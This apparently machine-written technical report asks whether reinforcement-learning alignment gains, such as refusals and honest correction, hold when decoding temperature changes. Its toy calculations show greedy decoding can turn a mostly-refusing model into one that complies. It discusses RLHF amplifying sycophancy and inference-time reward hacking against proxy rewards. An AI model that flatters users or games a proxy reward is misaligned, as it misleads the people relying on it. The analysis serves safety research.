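# Do alignment gains from reinforcement learning survive changes in decoding temperature?

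## How models are trained by sampling and deployed at a chosen temperature

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one. Temperature controls how random the pick is. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, to be honest and to give answers that people prefer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers by random sampling and the training makes the better ones more likely. Whoever uses the model afterwards may pick tokens differently, and the question is whether the results of the training still hold.

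Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a burglary, and after training 60 of every 100 sampled answers are refusals. A customer then runs the model with the randomness switched off, so the same request always gets the same answer. The 60% refusal rate doesn't determine whether that answer is a refusal, so the model could refuse the request every time or help every time.

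### Temperature, greedy decoding and truncation

The model gives each candidate token *i* a score, z_i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, after dividing each of them by the temperature T:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At a temperature of T = 1, the sampling probabilities are the model's own. Any other temperature raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favours the likely tokens, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which makes the probabilities more equal.

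Suppose that in the burglary case the first token decides how the answer goes, and that only three tokens have a real chance. "Sure" opens an answer that helps. "Sorry" and "I" (as in "I can't help with that") open refusals. Their scores are 2.08, 1.95 and 1.61, whose exponentials are about 8, 7 and 5, so at T = 1 the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The other temperatures follow from the formula:

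| First token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 100% | 46% | 40% | 37% |
| "Sorry" | 0% | 36% | 35% | 34% |
| "I" | 0% | 18% | 25% | 29% |
| Refusals together | 0% | 54% | 60% | 63% |

Dividing by zero is undefined, so the T = 0 column shows the limit, in which the highest-scoring token takes all the probability. This is called greedy decoding. The model that refused 60% of the time at T = 1 never refuses at T = 0, because its refusals split their probability between two openings, each less likely than the single opening for helpful answers. If every refusal had begun with "Sorry", at 60% against 40% for "Sure", the refusal rate would have been 55% at T = 2, 69% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely, and whether that token begins a refusal depends on the model and the prompt.

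Most services have offered a second control, top-p, which cuts off unlikely tokens altogether. The software goes down the list from the most probable token until the probabilities add up to the chosen value, then discards the rest. In the example from Google's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only A and B to choose between. A top-p of 0.75 in the burglary case would keep "Sure" and "Sorry" and drop "I". Refusals would fall from 60% to 47% with the temperature still at 1. (Top-k is a cruder version that keeps a fixed number of tokens.)

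### Training on sampled answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers start with a model already fine-tuned on good example answers, called the reference policy. A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference policy generates pairs of answers, and people mark the better one in each pair. Developers then use these marks to fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to any answer. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of comparisons, and an answer two points ahead wins 88%.

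The reinforcement learning then repeats a short loop:

1. The current policy answers a training prompt by random sampling. Each such answer is a rollout.
2. The reward model scores the rollout.
3. The training code subtracts a KL penalty, which is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the rollout has become than it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a rollout that is now four times as likely loses 0.14 points.
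4. An algorithm, commonly PPO (proximal policy optimisation), changes the model's weights so that rollouts with better scores than expected become likelier and worse ones less likely.

The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, it also preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. In symbols, the whole procedure looks for the policy π that maximises

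$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts x, with y the answer, r its reward and π_ref the reference policy. (The optimal policy has a simple closed form, from which one can work out what cooling does to it.) The first term is an average over sampled answers. The most probable answer has no special place in it and counts only in proportion to how often it turns up. So a rising reward in training is direct evidence about sampled answers, and evidence about the greedy answer only by inference.

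The sampling has to be random because the update works by comparing the scores of different rollouts. If every rollout for a prompt is the same text, they all get the same score, and the algorithm gets no signal about which answers are better. It also can't reward an answer that the policy never produces. Fireworks AI, a company that runs and fine-tunes models for customers, requires at least two rollouts per prompt in its reinforcement fine-tuning service. The service rejects a rollout temperature of 0 on the grounds that greedy sampling "collapses exploration". The defaults are four rollouts, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-k of 40, and the company recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 1.0 for RLHF. One vendor's defaults are weak evidence about what the large laboratories do, but they show that "trained at temperature 1" is only an approximation.

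DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without the loop. It trains directly on stored pairs, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Pairs that the model gets most wrong weigh most in the update. There are no rollouts during training, so the only sampling temperature in the story is the one at which somebody once generated the stored answers.

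DPO measures progress relative to the reference policy, so its loss can fall without changing what greedy decoding produces. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular refusal a probability of 10% and the rejected, helpful answer 60%, and training moves them to 30% and 45%. The odds in favour of the refusal have improved fourfold and the loss has fallen, but the rejected answer is still more likely. A customer who samples will see the refusal more often, but one who always takes the more likely answer will still get the rejected one.

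### Which temperatures deployed models use

Concern about temperature often rests on the assumption that a model is trained near T = 1 and then run at a lower temperature. Low temperatures used to be common and in places still are. Cohere's help page *Temperature* recommends starting at 1 but using lower values for tasks with a correct answer, such as question answering. Some safety tools used much lower values. Pouyanpi (2025), in *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models*, reports that NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for putting checks around a model, ran its checks of user input and model output at a temperature of 0.001. These calls failed on OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, because o1, o3 and most of the GPT-5 series accepted only a temperature of 1. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users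 who had requested 0.2 got the same error, and one objected that reasoning did not justify removing the setting.

The temperature setting has not come back for requests in which the model reasons first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature and top-p from all such requests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so outside developers cannot set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and the ban does not apply when they do.

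Anthropic also restricted its sampling settings within about a year. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, developers could still set temperature or top-p, but no longer both. Anthropic dropped the sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Developers moving to the current Fable 5.2 should leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

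In November 2025, Google strongly recommended keeping temperature at its default of 1.0 in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. It also warned developers on its cloud platform that lower values could lead to looping or worse performance. On 21 July 2026, Google deprecated the sampling settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature they receive, and Google intends later generations to return an error instead. Gemini 3.7 Flash also ignores it, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. That leaves open which temperature Google's own servers use, but 1.0 is the natural guess because it is the default for Gemini 3.

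Software built on these models can be slow to adapt to changes in how they handle temperature. The maintainers of home-generative-agent, a home-automation assistant, discovered that their program had been sending Gemini models a default temperature of 0.2 without logging it. They concluded that this had reduced quality in every standard Gemini installation. Quite possibly it had affected none of them, because the program's default model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignores the temperature setting.

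Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has access to its token scores and can decode in any way, including greedily. The default temperature may still be 1. EmpirioLabs, which hosts Google's open-weight Gemma 4, defaults to a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, and accepts temperatures from 0 to 2.

The strongest closed models no longer fit the pattern of training at a high temperature and deployment at a lower one. Open-weight models and closed models that accept a temperature setting still fit it when users lower the temperature. Deployment temperature can also be higher than training temperature, as when a customer trains a model at Fireworks AI's default of 0.7 and serves it at 1.0. Outsiders cannot test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 at a range of temperatures, so they can only study open-weight models and closed models that still accept the setting. Google's warnings about looping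 and poor performance don't fill this gap, because those problems are not much evidence of whether a model refuses or is honest.

### Level, gain and decision

"The gain survives at low temperature" is ambiguous, and much of the evidence looks better or worse depending on how one reads it. This report uses three terms to separate the possible meanings. The *level* is the trained model's score at a given temperature, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. The *gain* is its lead over the untrained model (the model before reinforcement learning) at the same temperature. The *decision* is what the trained model does on each prompt.

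Here are invented refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts:

| | T = 1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 90% | 91% |
| Untrained model | 60% | 90% |
| Gain | 30 points | 1 point |

At T = 0 the trained model still refuses about as often, but its gain over the untrained model has almost disappeared. This can happen without anything unusual in either model. Suppose that, at T = 1, the untrained model refuses 65% of the time on each of 90 prompts and 15% of the time on each of another ten, for an average of 60%. If greedy decoding gives the more frequent response to each prompt, the model refuses 90 of the 100 at T = 0. Greedy decoding alone has then raised the refusal rate by nearly as much as training did at T = 1.

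The first row is enough for someone who only wants a model that refuses, but someone deciding whether the training is worth its cost for a greedy deployment needs the last row. The trained model's refusal rate can also fall while the gain stays the same. If at T = 1.5 the trained model refused 70% of the prompts and the untrained model 40%, the gain would still be 30 points, although the trained model's refusal rate would have dropped by 20 points.

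A model's compliance rate can stay nearly the same across temperatures even when its decisions on individual prompts change. With one answer per prompt, the trained model in the table complies with ten of the 100 requests at T = 1 and nine at T = 0. If the two sets do not overlap, its behaviour has changed on 19 prompts, while its score has moved by only one point. To detect such changes, researchers have to compare the answers prompt by prompt.

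Measuring a gain also requires running a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning at every temperature in the comparison. Many released models come without such a copy. Experiments on them can establish levels and decisions, but they cannot separate the effect of the training at a given temperature from the effect of the temperature itself.

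## What lowering the temperature does to a reward-trained model in theory

The optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact formula, which lets us calculate how a lower temperature changes the reward. The calculation applies the temperature to the probability of each whole answer. Real decoders apply it to one token at a time, which generally gives a different distribution, so the results below describe an idealised decoder as well as an idealised policy.

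### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training can give the possible answers any probabilities that sum to 1. Written out as a sum over answers, the training objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in three lines. Add a Lagrange multiplier μ to enforce the sum, differentiate with respect to the probability of each answer, and set the result to zero:

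$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

Rearranging shows that log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer reweighted according to its reward.

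According to the formula, the odds between two answers under π* are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by the exponential of their reward gap divided by β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from this, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that a modest difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. They also conclude that two answers with the same reward keep exactly the odds they had before training, however small β is.

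The exponential effect can be very large. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1. In its example, 80% of raters prefer the first of two answers. If the reference policy assigns the two equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. This leaves almost no randomness for a temperature setting to act on. Temperature matters when the reward gap is small or the reference policy strongly favoured the worse answer.

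### Applying a temperature to whole answers

Running the optimal policy at temperature T means raising each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta T}\right)$$

At T = 0.5 the reward counts double, as if β had been halved. But the reference policy's probabilities are also squared, so the tendencies the model had before training count double too. Slocum and colleagues derive the same formula by changing the training objective. They split the KL penalty into a bonus for varied output and a penalty for text that is unlikely under the reference policy, and give each its own weight. Lowering the temperature of the optimal policy to T has the same effect as training with the variety bonus multiplied by T and the penalty unchanged.

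The two amplified terms can conflict. Suppose the reference policy answers a harmful request with help 70% of the time and has two wordings of a refusal, at 15% each. The reward is 1 for either refusal and 0 for helping. Training multiplies the weight of each refusal by exp(1/β). If that factor is 4, the weights become 0.70 for helping and 0.60 for each refusal, so the policy refuses 1.20/1.90 of the time, or 63.2%. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the weights to 0.49, 0.36 and 0.36, which lowers the refusal rate to 59.5%. Greedy choice of the whole answer always produces help, because 0.70 is still the largest single weight.

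| Share of refusals | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 48.1% | 30.0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Trained, exp(1/β) = 4 | 64.9% | 63.2% | 59.5% | 0% |
| Trained, exp(1/β) = 8 | 72.4% | 77.4% | 85.5% | 100% |

With a factor of 8, the weights are 0.70, 1.20 and 1.20, and the harmful answer becomes steadily less likely as the temperature falls. Lowering the temperature changes from harmful to helpful at a factor of 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7, where each refusal is as likely as the harmful answer. When the reward gap is a full point, factors of 4 and 8 require a β of 0.72 and 0.48, both well above the usual range. At β = 0.1, the same factors occur when the reward model scores refusal only 0.14 or 0.21 points higher than the harmful answer.

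In the weakly trained case, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 reduces the trained model's refusal rate by almost four points but increases its lead over the reference policy from 33 points to 51, because the reference policy's refusal rate falls much faster. Under greedy decoding (T = 0) the lead disappears, although the trend between the two higher temperatures would suggest that it is largest there.

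The gain can vanish in this way, but at the optimum it cannot become negative. At any temperature, the optimally trained policy is the reference policy at that same temperature with each answer reweighted by exp(r/(βT)). Reweighting by an increasing function of reward cannot lower the average reward. So on every prompt, an ideally trained model scores at least as well as its untrained version on the reward it was trained on, as long as both use the same temperature, though its own score can still fall when the temperature is lowered.

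### When a lower temperature raises the reward

Let s = 1/T, so that a larger s means a lower temperature, and write π_s for the tempered policy. Differentiating the logarithm of π_s(y) with respect to s gives log π*(y) minus its average under π_s. Multiplying by the reward and averaging turns this into a covariance:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \log \pi^*) = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\beta}$$

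with the covariances and the variance taken under π_s. Lowering the temperature raises the average reward if the better answers tend to be the ones that the trained policy finds more likely. The variance term always pushes in that direction. The other term pushes against it when the reference policy regarded the better answers as unlikely, and lowering the temperature hurts if that old reluctance outweighs what training added.

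Cooling helps as long as the reference policy's log-probability falls, on average, by less than 1/β for each extra point of reward. In the refusal example it falls by 1.54 per point (the logarithm of 0.70/0.15). Training at a factor of 4 makes 1/β equal to 1.39, which is too small for cooling to help, while training at a factor of 8 makes it 2.08, which is large enough.

With β = 0.1 the threshold is 10, so cooling would still favour a better answer that was up to about 22,000 times less likely than a worse one before training. Differences in length can exceed that margin, because the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. An answer with 50 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, is about 70,000 times less likely because of those tokens alone. Raters who reward thorough answers could therefore produce a strongly negative covariance with the reference policy, while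 a short stock refusal would have an advantage because it has fewer tokens. This is an inference from the formula and would have to be checked on real models.

The covariance can also change sign as the temperature falls, because the average is over the tempered policy, not the original one. Suppose a trained policy gives one good answer 30% of the time, thirty other good answers 1% each, and two bad answers 20% each. Its share of good answers is 60% at T = 1, 54% at T = 0.5, 72% at T = 0.25 and 100% under greedy decoding. Mild cooling mainly takes probability from the thirty rare answers, and further cooling moves it from the two bad answers to the top one. Cooling can also reduce the share of good answers to zero. A model that refuses 99.9% of the time, spread evenly over more than a thousand wordings, would comply under greedy decoding if the remaining 0.1% were a single compliant text.

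Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove a more general form of the first equality. Their power distribution raises the probability of each whole answer to a power above 1 and renormalises. They show that, as the exponent increases, the average of any reward changes at a rate equal to that reward's covariance with the answer's log-probability. They also show that the power distribution is the optimum of KL-penalised training in which the reward is the model's own log-probability. Running a model at a whole-answer temperature of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to a second round of training, with β = 1, that rewards answers to which the model already assigns high probability and does not use the original reward model.

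Tomihari and Sato experimented on mathematics problems with a model that had not undergone such reinforcement learning, so their results test the covariance rule, not whether an alignment gain survives. With an exponent of 4, sampled approximately by a slow accept-or-reject procedure, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH500 problems rose from 50.8% to 71.4%. A copy with random weights also shifted towards answers to which it assigned higher probability, but its accuracy stayed at zero because likelihood in that model was unrelated to correctness. They then scored the answers with artificial rewards whose correlation with log-probability ranged from positive to negative. The change in reward was roughly proportional to the covariance.

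Human preference data provide some evidence about the sign of the reference term. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to text that was more typical under a base model, with a fitted weight of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This preference makes the covariance more positive, so on ordinary questions a lower temperature should tend to raise the trained reward. It also means that training has already sharpened the model. If the reward contains w times log π_ref, the optimal policy contains the reference policy raised to the power 1 + w/β before any change in temperature. (The fitted weights apply to log-likelihood per token, so one can't put them straight into this whole-answer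 formula.) Because the pairs match on correctness, the result doesn't cover the case that matters most for safety, where the typical answer is wrong.

A benchmark score averages over prompts, and lowering the temperature may help on some and hurt on others. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) analyses a simple case with two possible responses to each prompt. Suppose the log-odds of the right response are normally distributed across prompts, with a mean and standard deviation of 1. By the paper's formula, sampling at T = 1 gives the right response about 70% of the time, and greedy decoding, which always takes the more likely response, gives it 84% of the time. If the mean is −1 instead, the figures are 30% and 16%. In this case, greedy decoding raises average accuracy when the mean is positive and lowers it when the mean is negative. Its effect on a single prompt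 depends on which response is more likely for that prompt, so it still gets a minority of prompts wrong every time when the mean is 1, and a minority right every time when the mean is −1.

### Strengthening the reward without the reference policy

Lowering the temperature is sometimes described as making a model follow its training more strongly. A different operation does that. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, change β alone, after training is over. Their target is the policy that training would have produced with a penalty of β/λ:

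$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r(y)}{\beta}\right) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The second form contains no reward because the ratio between the trained and reference probabilities already encodes it. At each step of generation, the software adds λ times the trained model's token scores to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. With λ = 2, the result is twice the trained scores minus the reference scores. A temperature of 0.5 also doubles the trained scores but doesn't subtract the reference scores, so the old preferences grow.

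In the refusal example, λ = 2 raises the weakly trained model's share of refusals from 63.2% to 87.3%, whereas a temperature of 0.5 lowered it to 59.5%. The average reward changes with λ at the rate Var(r)/β, which is never negative. Changing λ requires running both models side by side, which takes about twice the time and memory. A customer who has only the trained model can lower its temperature but cannot change λ.

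Liu and colleagues illustrated the method with one prompt, a request for help making a fake credit card, on Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. The untrained version (λ = 0) gave steps to follow. At λ = 1/6 the model expressed disapproval but still offered an overview, and at λ = 1 it advised against the crime. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but words ran together and the text was losing coherence. In a larger test on summaries, a judge model preferred values of λ above 1 to the original setting, and models retrained from scratch with the smaller penalty gave similar results to the method.

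The advantage doesn't carry over to every model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared λ = 2 with ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares answers to difficult user requests. The win rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 45.5% to 58.0%, but that of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 15.6% to 9.9%, so a real model's answers can evidently get worse even when an idealised reward is guaranteed to rise.

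Wang and colleagues put temperature and realignment into one family. Their "tempered and tilted" distribution gives the reference policy and the reward separate weights:

$$\pi_{a,b}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{a}\,\exp(b\,r(y))$$

Realignment keeps a at 1 and varies b. Changing a trained model's temperature instead multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays at the value set by β during training. Greedily choosing a whole answer means picking the most probable one, which depends only on that ratio.

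The ratio matters most when the reward is flawed. Wang and colleagues gave multiple-choice science questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, and restricted its answers to a single letter, which let them compute the distribution exactly. They paired the model with an artificial reward that picked the right option at a chosen rate. Without the reward, sampling from the model was right 63.4% of the time and greedy choice 66.1%. Following the reward alone was exactly as accurate as the reward, so a reward that was right on half the questions did worse than no reward. They found the best weights using 200 questions with known answers. For an accurate reward the best a was close to zero, and for a mediocre one it was larger, because the model's own confidence helped correct the reward's mistakes. Once the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, the best b was negative, so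 the system did better by favouring options with lower reward.

This experiment did not involve reinforcement learning or refusals, but it is relevant to what changing the temperature can repair. If training gave a faulty reward too much weight relative to the reference policy, lowering the temperature does not correct the imbalance and makes the model act on it more consistently. Raising the temperature makes the mistakes less frequent, but it does the same to everything else the model favours.

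### The trained reward and the behaviour one cares about

So far r has been the reward used in training. Developers care about something else, such as whether an answer is true, for which the reward model is a stand-in. Call that quantity g. The same derivation gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}(g, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)}{\beta}$$

A covariance has replaced the variance, and it can be negative. The guarantee that the gain never falls below zero disappears with it.

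Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, is a good test case because raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose that before training, a model corrects a false claim 80% of the time and agrees with it 20% of the time, and that it has only one wording for each response. The reward model scores agreement 0.2 points higher, and β is 0.1. After training, the model corrects the claim 35% of the time at T = 1, 23% at T = 0.5, and never under greedy choice. The average score from the reward model rises with each reduction in temperature.

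Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the corresponding result for training. Optimising the reward makes a behaviour more common exactly when it covaries positively with exp(r/β) among the reference policy's answers. Under weak training pressure, the direction depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward, but under strong pressure a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse it. The size of the shift is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the reference policy's rate of agreement, so a model that almost never agrees with false claims has little agreement to amplify. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and led to drift in every configuration tested.

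A toy experiment by Liu and colleagues clearly shows the difference between r and g. They trained a small summarising model on a reward that checked only whether the summary had the desired length. As they increased λ, the length reward rose but the summaries got worse. In another test, a model trained not to invent claims when rewriting arguments did well at λ = 2 but copied its input word for word at λ = 5.

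*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover as one optimises harder against a proxy reward. The paper mainly studies best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The familiar pattern there is a rise followed by a fall. A developer who chose β by judging answers sampled at T = 1 may have stopped training near the peak of that curve. Lowering the temperature afterwards puts more weight on the reward and could push the model past the peak. It also puts more weight on the reference policy, which may limit the decline or worsen it, depending on whether the reference policy favours the better answers to that prompt.

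### How far real training is from the optimum

All the results that split π* into a reference part and a reward part assume that training has reached the optimum, but actual training stops short of it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and similar algorithms optimise surrogates that only approximate the KL-penalised objective. Shapira and colleagues expect PPO to come close to the optimum only when it runs near convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. The derivation also allowed the probabilities for each prompt to be set separately, which a network cannot do because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

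The shortfall appears to be large in how models rank answers, which matters at low temperatures. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examined whether preference-trained models give the preferred answer in a stored pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the leading models did so in fewer than 60% of pairs, well below what the same objective would give if training optimised it perfectly. The paper attributes the gap to DPO's difficulty in reversing even mild ranking errors in the reference model. The test used stored texts rather than the model's own greedy answers, so the result doesn't estimate how greedy decoding performs. But it is a reason not to assume that the reward term outweighs the reference term just because β is small.

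This objection doesn't affect the identity that Tomihari and Sato proved, which holds for any policy, however badly trained, provided that one uses the policy's actual log-probabilities and doesn't split them into two parts. With an open-weight model, researchers can sample answers at T = 1, score them for refusal or truthfulness, and check whether the better answers are more probable under the model. They can then work out whether a small change in whole-answer temperature would raise or lower the score, without access to the reward model or the reference policy. They still have to run the model at T = 0 to find out what happens there.

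## Why per-token temperature does not sharpen whole answers

The formulas in the last section apply the temperature to complete answers. An ordinary decoder can't do that, because it has to pick the first token before the rest of the answer exists. Instead, it applies the temperature and rescales the probabilities at every token. The power distribution, whose exponent α corresponds to 1/T, is rescaled only once, across all possible answers. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that this difference is why the two methods generally give answers different probabilities, even when α = 1/T.

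### A two-step example

Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Opening B has probability 0.6 and six equally likely continuations, so each complete B answer has probability 0.1.

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the decoder squares the probabilities of the openings. This gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, and A's share falls to 0.16/0.52, or 31%. The power distribution instead squares the probabilities of whole answers. This gives 0.16 for A and six times 0.01 for B, and A's share rises to 0.16/0.22, or 73%.

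| Share of answers opening with A | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature on each token | 45% | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| Temperature on whole answers | 25% | 40% | 73% | 98% | 100% |

Greedy decoding picks B and then gives one of the six B answers, although the A answer is four times as likely as any of them. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call per-token temperature "myopic" for this reason in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*. In their example, a model answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with a probability of 0.3 each, and gives an irrelevant answer the remaining 10% of the time. Two of the good answers start with the token "tap", so lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 makes them more likely and reduces the probability of "close door" from 30% to about 20%. Applying the same temperature to whole answers would keep the three equally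 likely.

Per-token temperature doesn't reliably control how varied the answers are. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature increases the entropy, or uncertainty, of a single choice, but they dispute the common claim that it makes a language model's text more diverse. In the two-step example, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the entropy of the whole answer from 1.75 to 1.67, because it moves probability to the opening that has only one continuation.

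### How far apart the two distributions are

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, state the difference as a proposition: low-temperature sampling does not sample from the power distribution. Their proof compares the weight that each method gives to a candidate for the next token. With both sums running over all the complete answers *y* that continue with that token, the weights are

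$$\text{per-token: } \Big(\sum_y p(y)\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{power distribution: } \sum_y p(y)^{\alpha}$$

Per-token temperature sums the probabilities of all the continuations that start with a token, then raises that sum to a power, so a token with many unlikely continuations benefits from their total. The power distribution raises each continuation's probability to the power before summing, which shrinks the contribution of each unlikely one.

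Karan and Du also work out when the two methods favour different openings. If one opening has probability ε and a single continuation, and the other has a larger probability ε′ spread evenly over N continuations, the methods disagree when ε is greater than ε′/N^(1−1/α). In the two-step example that threshold is 0.245, well below A's 0.4.

Tomihari and Sato extend the comparison to any two candidate tokens, *a* and *b*, however unevenly the probability is spread over what follows. They divide the odds of *a* against *b* under the power distribution by the same odds under per-token temperature and get

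$$\exp\big((1-\alpha)\,(H_\alpha(a) - H_\alpha(b))\big)$$

Here H_α is the Rényi entropy of the continuations after each token. It measures how spread out they are, and a higher α makes it depend more on the most likely ones. The exponential of H_α can be read as an effective number of continuations. That number is 6 for six equally likely continuations, and about 3.3 at α = 2 if one of the six has probability 0.5 and the others have 0.1 each. In the two-step example, the formula gives a factor of 6, which matches the change from odds of 0.16 to 0.36 to odds of 0.16 to 0.06.

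Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two distributions can be arbitrarily close to disjoint even when every answer is two tokens long. For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 1/11 and B with probability 10/11, and that A has one continuation while B has 10,000 equally likely ones. At α = 2, about 1% of answers sampled with per-token temperature start with A, compared with about 99% of those sampled from the power distribution.

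### Low-temperature sampling with a correction

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove a theorem that turns one distribution into the other. For a candidate token *v*, with *c* running over every way of finishing the answer after it,

$$p_{\text{pow}}(v) \propto p(v)^{\alpha}\,\zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v) = \sum_c p(c \mid v)^{\alpha}$$

The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The second corrects for the token's possible continuations, and it equals 1 if there is only one and gets smaller as the probability spreads out among them. In the two-step example, it is 1 for A and 1/6 for B. The last token of an answer has no continuation, so the two methods give it the same probabilities.

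A decoder can't calculate ζ from the model's scores, because ζ depends on text the model hasn't written yet. Ji and colleagues estimate it by generating eight trial continuations for each of eight candidate tokens. Karan and Du's accept-or-reject procedure avoids ζ but generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature setting applies neither correction.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model that answers "what is 2 + 2" by either planning or guessing. It plans 40% of the time, and is right 95% of the time when it plans and 55% when it guesses. At T = 0.25, the model plans only 16% of the time with per-token sampling, compared with 55% under the power distribution. Their probabilities imply that per-token sampling still raises accuracy from 71% to 74%, while the power distribution raises it to 86%. Per-token sampling improves accuracy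 despite the reduced planning because a lower temperature also makes the guesses right more often.

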